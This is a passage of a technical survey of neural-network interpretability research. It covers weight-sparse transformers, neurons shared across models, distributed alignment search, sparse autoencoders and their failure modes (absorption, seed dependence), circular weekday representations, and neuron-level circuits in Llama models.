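Researchers can also train a model in a way that discourages mixing. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models at OpenAI, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates would have used up scarce connections.

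This restriction also means the residual stream can no longer be rotated freely. A neuron that reads one coordinate through one connection would need two connections if that coordinate and another were rotated by 45 degrees. The restriction therefore gives the stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

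The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which lets the model produce the matching closing mark. Gao and colleagues checked whether the parts of this circuit kept the same meaning across all of the training data, not only on this task, and found that only some did so exactly.

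Even in these models, circuits for more complex tasks often spread concepts over several units that also did other things, though there was much less mixing than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful in itself, or that their models may still have been too narrow. The researchers examined only three circuits in detail and chose them because these looked simple, so the typical circuit is probably harder to understand.

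For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting text. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted text better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Single-concept units are thus possible in a language model, but ordinary training favors mixing concepts because it takes fewer resources.

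### Neurons that recur across models

If training gives important concepts their own neurons and mixes the rest in arbitrary ways, separately trained models should have similar dedicated neurons but different mixed ones. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier found a small set of neurons that recur across separately trained GPT-2 models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Amil Dravid and colleagues, June 2026) reports how the number of shared neurons changes as models grow.

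Dravid and colleagues gave pairs of language models the same 10 million tokens of text and correlated the activations of every MLP neuron in one model with those of every MLP neuron in the other. They matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart, and called the matched neurons Rosetta Neurons. The models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and had from about 100 million to 30 billion weights. They also compared image models with up to 5 billion weights, using 50,000 generated pictures.

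In both cases the number of shared neurons closely followed a power law:

shared neurons = *c* × (total neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about three to five times as many shared ones, but they make up only a third to a half as large a share of the total. In untrained networks there were few matches and no steady growth. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer corresponded to the same inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without a trend.

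The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the others did not. For language models, Dravid and colleagues scored each neuron by comparing its output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. A high score meant the neuron strongly affected a small set of tokens. The average score rose with model size for shared neurons but stayed near zero for the others. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The proportion of "yes" answers rose with model size for shared neurons and fell for the others.

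Larger Pythia models also had more shared neurons that activated most strongly on computer code and mathematics. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the larger ones had not seen more code.

In a more demanding test, Dravid and colleagues found a shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B whose strongest activations came from JavaScript. They ranked a separate collection of functions in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation, then took the highest-ranked functions until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They made a second selection in the same way, using a JavaScript neuron from the same layer that was not shared. Finally, they trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript.

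| How the functions were chosen | F1 score for finding JavaScript | Perplexity on new JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| JavaScript neuron that was not shared | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Shared JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| By the correct labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score of 0.98 is much stronger evidence than a list of top examples, because Dravid and colleagues chose the neuron on one set of data and tested it on another, and the score accounts for the JavaScript the neuron missed. But they specified how much JavaScript the procedure should select, so it did not have to find a threshold. The collection also contained only code, so the test could not show whether the neuron responds to something unrelated in ordinary prose. The result also covers only one neuron, which they chose because it looked promising.

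### A model of how neurons are allocated

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a mathematical model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank the features by importance and assume that the feature of rank *r* has importance

*w*ᵣ = *C* × *r*^(−β), with β greater than 1

so importance falls steadily from one feature to the next. They then measure how well a feature is isolated in the neuron that represents it best:

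*s*ᵣ = variation due to the feature ÷ (variation due to other features + fixed noise)

If a feature accounts for three quarters of the variation in a neuron, *s* is 3. If *s* is greater than 1, the feature accounts for more than half of the variation, so no other feature can also account for more than half of it.

The benefit of isolating a feature is how much better one can estimate it from that neuron. If the feature and the noise both follow a normal distribution, and the feature has a variance of 1, the uncertainty that remains after reading the neuron is 1/(1 + *s*). Raising *s* from 0 to 1 halves the uncertainty, but raising it from 9 to 10 reduces it only from 1/10 to 1/11. Measured as information, the benefit is proportional to log(1 + *s*). The model also assumes that the total variation in a layer grows no faster than its number of neurons, *N*. Since every neuron has some fixed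 noise, this limits the total isolation. The best allocation therefore maximises

Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

where κ is a constant.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, or it would pay to move some from one feature to another. The value of a little more is *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ). Setting this equal for all of them, and calling the rank at which isolation runs out *r*₀, gives

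*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1

for features up to rank *r*₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up the isolation, with rank treated as a continuous quantity, gives

κ*N* = *r*₀^β/(β − 1) − β*r*₀/(β − 1) + 1

For large *N* the first term dominates, so *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β). If two models can share a neuron only when its isolation is above some fixed threshold, the number of shared neurons grows at the same rate. Because β is greater than 1, the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the total number of neurons.

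With β = 2, the total isolation is simply (*r*₀ − 1)². The table shows what happens when it quadruples.

| Rank of feature | Isolation with a total of 81 | Isolation with a total of 324 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 360 |
| 2 | 24 | 89 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3, nine features qualify, up from five. The five that already qualified become much cleaner, which matches the finding that shared neurons are more selective in larger models. Most of the remaining neurons must still represent the many less important features.

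The model also explains why isolation should make neurons recur. If the unwanted variation in two models is unrelated, the correlation between their best neurons for a feature is

1/√((1 + 1/*s*)(1 + 1/*s*′))

where *s* and *s*′ are the isolation in each model. This is 0.75 if both are 3, but only 0.5 if both are 1.

The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between 2 and about 1.4. Dravid and colleagues do not measure the importance of features separately, so the model fits the exponents but does not predict them. They also reproduced the power law in simulations, but they built the predicted isolation into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore confirm that the matching method would detect such a pattern, not that training produces it.

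A more serious limitation is that the model rewards a network only for what can be read from a single neuron. A later unit can read a combination of neurons just as easily, so the model assumes part of what it is meant to explain. It also assumes that there are always more features than neurons, and that features with zero isolation are still present in mixed form, even though zero isolation, taken literally, would mean that no neuron responds to the feature. The arbitrary mixtures could equally come from the random starting weights, which also differ between models.

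The measures of selectivity also have limits. A neuron could affect only a few output tokens and still activate in several unrelated situations. Dravid and colleagues tested GPT-5.4's judgments by asking it to predict which of ten new pictures would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But five of the pictures were among those that activated the neuron most strongly and the other five came from the weaker half, so the test left out many of the cases in between. Dravid and colleagues treat both measures as evidence about trends across many neurons, not about individual ones.

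The power law held for the image model DINOv2 but failed for its successor, DINOv3. DINOv3's training added a requirement that its internal representations keep some of their statistics from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this requirement changed how the model assigned features to neurons.

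## Directions and learned features as substitutes for units

If a network represents a concept as a direction across many units, researchers could stop inspecting single units and look for directions instead.

A layer has a limited number of units but infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose which directions to study. They can start from a concept and look for the directions that represent it, or they can train a second network to produce a long list of directions and then work out what each one represents.

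### Swapping a direction between inputs

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) takes the first approach. Its method, distributed alignment search (DAS), tests a direction by copying the layer's value along it from one input to another. Suppose a layer of two units represents the number of apples in a sentence along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the number of pears along (−0.8, 0.6). Sentence A mentions one apple and two pears, and sentence B mentions three apples and five pears. The aim is to change the layer's apple count for sentence A from one to three without changing its pear count.

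| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Apples | Pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sentence B | −2.2 | 5.4 | 3 | 5 |
| A, with unit 1 copied from B | −2.2 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 2.96 |
| A, with the apple direction copied from B | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3 | 2 |

Copying unit 1 changes both numbers and gets neither right, while copying the direction does exactly what we wanted. If *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation vector is

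*h*′ = *h*(A) + (*u* · *h*(B) − *u* · *h*(A)) *u*

where *u* · *h* measures how strongly the direction is present in *h*. If a concept needs several dimensions, the method swaps several perpendicular directions together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that copying a single neuron is often just the special case with no rotation.

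In a real model, nobody knows *u* in advance, so DAS learns it by keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting the directions until the swaps have the intended effect on the output. The usual score, described in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), is interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. The original method learns a rotation of the whole space. *RAVEL* (2024) saves computation by learning only the directions to be swapped, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many directions to use.

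A high score on new inputs is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the swap changes what the model does. But the researcher has to name the concept and predict its effect before the search begins. Failures are also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, using 1,024 pairs of problems to train the search. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the right answer once in one version of the model and eight times in another. The carry might be in a layer the study did not search, or in a form that no swap of directions can isolate, or the training may have missed it.

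### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not require anyone to name a concept first. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that takes an activation vector *h* from the model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few learned directions:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), then *ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature. The matching column of *W*_d is that feature's direction, and the matching row of *W*ₑ determines when the feature turns on. The list of features, called a dictionary, is usually much longer than *h*. Training minimises

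loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations.

An SAE feature is itself a unit in a network built on top of the model. If the method worked perfectly, it would turn a distributed code into a local one, as the ReLU unit with a bias of −2.5 did for the chimpanzee. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the larger hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let people check that the model would never lie.

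Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are usually spread over a great many neurons, so tracing how one feature affects another through an MLP block can involve an unmanageable number of them. They train a transcoder, which has the same equations and penalty as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP block's output from its input. The direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later feature's input direction. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

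### Splitting and absorption

Whoever trains an SAE has to choose the size of its dictionary. This again raises Plaut and McClelland's objection that a theory of dedicated units must specify which things get a unit. As dictionaries grow, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra, geometry and so on. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this splitting with a simple concept, the first letter of a word, in published SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had two features for L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase.

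Chanin and colleagues do not consider such splits a serious problem, because both features are easy to recognise. Still, whether the model has "a feature for L" depends on the dictionary. They also cite work in which a second SAE, trained on the first SAE's directions, broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation vector for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE can represent this word in two ways:

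| | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2λ |
| Absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41λ |

In the second row, the "short" feature points halfway between the two concepts, so it rebuilds the whole vector alone. The penalty is smaller, so training favours this solution, and the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short". This works only because "short" always starts with S. When Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on four artificial features that occurred independently, the SAEs recovered all four perfectly, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

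The same thing happens in real SAEs. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature detected words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not activate for "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "starts with S" component from its direction eliminated its effect on the model's spelling of the word.

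Someone who looked only at the main feature's top examples would see words starting with S and not notice that "short" was missing. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Larger dictionaries and sparser features made it more common. Transcoders have the same kind of sparsity penalty, so their loss doesn't prevent absorption either.

### Comparison with supervised methods

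Chanin and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe to detect each first letter, and no SAE's best feature performed as well. Arora and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025, one led by Subhash Kantamneni and the other by Zhengxuan Wu, as evidence that supervised methods often outperform SAEs.

This comparison favours the probe, which learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect. An SAE is trained without labels and may reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. But once a researcher knows the concept and has examples, the probe is usually the better detector. An SAE feature that misses arbitrary cases of a concept would be a poor choice for monitoring something like deception.

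### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

If SAEs found the directions a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other SAE. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

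Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its match in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so someone who had trained only that second SAE would probably not have found the feature.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported, based on two seeds, that its training was robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with high agreement used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. They also found ReLU SAEs to be more stable than TopK ones. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while larger dictionaries reduced it. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the model's own features.

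*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence, based on 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The researchers matched features only by output direction, so the 75% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

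Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen stable and unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones because these activate less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meanings.

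Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions change. This is the same freedom to rotate the axes that makes single units uninformative in a layer without a privileged basis. The shared region covers roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions by their measure, so two such regions would overlap a good deal by chance. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked nearly as well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.7 in both cases.

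### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs a model's activations exactly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time, and explained 85% of the variance in the activations. The features don't capture the remaining 15%, so a concept missing from the dictionary may be there.

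An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activation vectors by adding up random selections, averaging 20 directions each, from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%. In the ideal case, where every direction was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, but the other three still found almost none.

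Korznikov and colleagues then compared SAEs for real models with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

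The version that came closest to a trained SAE was not very random, so the results are less damning than they look. Each direction in that version could move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions could not move, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.

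The probe test is the weakest, since completely fixed random directions scored 0.70 on it, the same as a trained SAE with equally sparse features. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Days of the week on a circle

SAEs also assume that each concept lies along a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. If Monday is at angle 0, day number *d* is at the point

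(cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7))

Tuesday and Sunday then have the same first coordinate, 0.62, so they can't be distinguished by that coordinate alone. Seven directions, each pointing at one day, could be used with a suitable threshold to identify the day, but no single direction represents the order of the week.

Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional representation irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A representation of latitude and longitude might be reducible, because the two coordinates could vary independently. A circle is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves at most two possible values for the other.

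Researchers tested whether language models use a circular representation of the days of the week by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the model's point on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, about as many as by guessing, so the presence of a circle doesn't show that a model can use it to answer them.

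Engels and colleagues found these circles with SAEs. Each circle is represented by a group of features with similar directions rather than by a single feature. When they fitted a circle to the plane of one such group in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it also worked in layer 6. A circle fitted to layer 8's activations without the SAE had almost no effect there. This supports using SAEs to find concepts, though researchers should interpret groups of features rather than single ones.

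Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moved the model's point towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but those for clock times were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane moved the prediction by one to two hours.

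When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the circle of weekdays in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. In ordinary web text, after they removed shifts that affected all seven days equally, the activations formed seven clusters with few in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Seven features could therefore be enough to identify the day, but seven points on a circle still need two dimensions, and a list of features leaves out their order. They note that a continuous concept, such as colour, might behave differently.

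### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should try neurons before replacing them with learned features. Neurons are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error and does not depend on the random seed of an auxiliary network.

Their main test used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "have" to "has". The score *m* is the difference between the model's raw outputs for the two verbs. They looked for a small circuit that could do the task with everything else averaged, and measured its faithfulness as

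(*m* for the circuit − *m* with everything averaged) / (*m* for the full model − *m* with everything averaged)

A circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour has a faithfulness of 1. The researchers selected circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs. They checked that replacing the circuit's activations with their averages destroyed the behaviour.

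Both measures were nearly perfect with about 200 MLP neurons, which is fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's neurons. A neuron that appears in the circuit at two positions in the sentence is counted twice. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about the same size. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, which have no privileged basis, unlike the neurons, circuits had to be about 100 times larger. Earlier comparisons had used these outputs to represent "neurons", which made SAEs look better than they should have.

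Whether neurons match SAE features also depends on how the circuit is chosen. Neurons were somewhat less efficient than SAE features with Integrated Gradients, a common method that estimates a neuron's importance by averaging its effect over several steps between two inputs. The gap closed with RelP, a method that treats the model's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers while tracing influence backwards from the output. Arora and colleagues found similar results in two Gemma 2 models.

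### Finding the way from Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next asked a version of the model trained to follow instructions for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital. They traced 257 neurons that contributed to the answer, after excluding 12 that were active in every task. They then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six clusters: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). Earlier work on a different model, using a kind of transcoder, had found the same six categories.

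Each cluster was tested by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the cluster's label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" neurons did not alter the top answer, even though their descriptions fitted the question. Other neurons may have the same effect, or the "state" neurons may contribute too little to matter.

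Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" cluster by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, scaling this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron can therefore control an important step in the model's reasoning.

### Few neurons for a task, several for each concept

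A small circuit does not imply that each concept in it has its own neuron. A circuit of 200 neurons might represent 200 concepts with one neuron each, or ten concepts with 20 neurons each. In both cases, a researcher who keeps those 200 neurons and replaces the activations of the rest with their averages will get the same faithfulness.

The neurons in these circuits look more like the second case. In the sentences about secretaries, Arora and colleagues list 14 leading neurons at the noun that determines whether the verb is singular or plural. The strongest accounts for only about a fifth of the group's total score. One of the most important responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another has negative activations for plural subjects in English and positive ones for what seem to be forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

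Similarly, in the circuit for the Dallas question, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Neither represents only Dallas, but together with the rest of the circuit they help the model reach the right answer. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

The clearest candidates for single-concept neurons came from addition. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and measured how much each neuron contributed to each answer. For every possible last digit, they found a neuron whose contribution separated sums with that digit from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 for neurons with the opposite effect. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, but its automatic description, based on ordinary text, was about the word "and" before lists. Another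 neuron scored above 0.9 for both 6 and 7.
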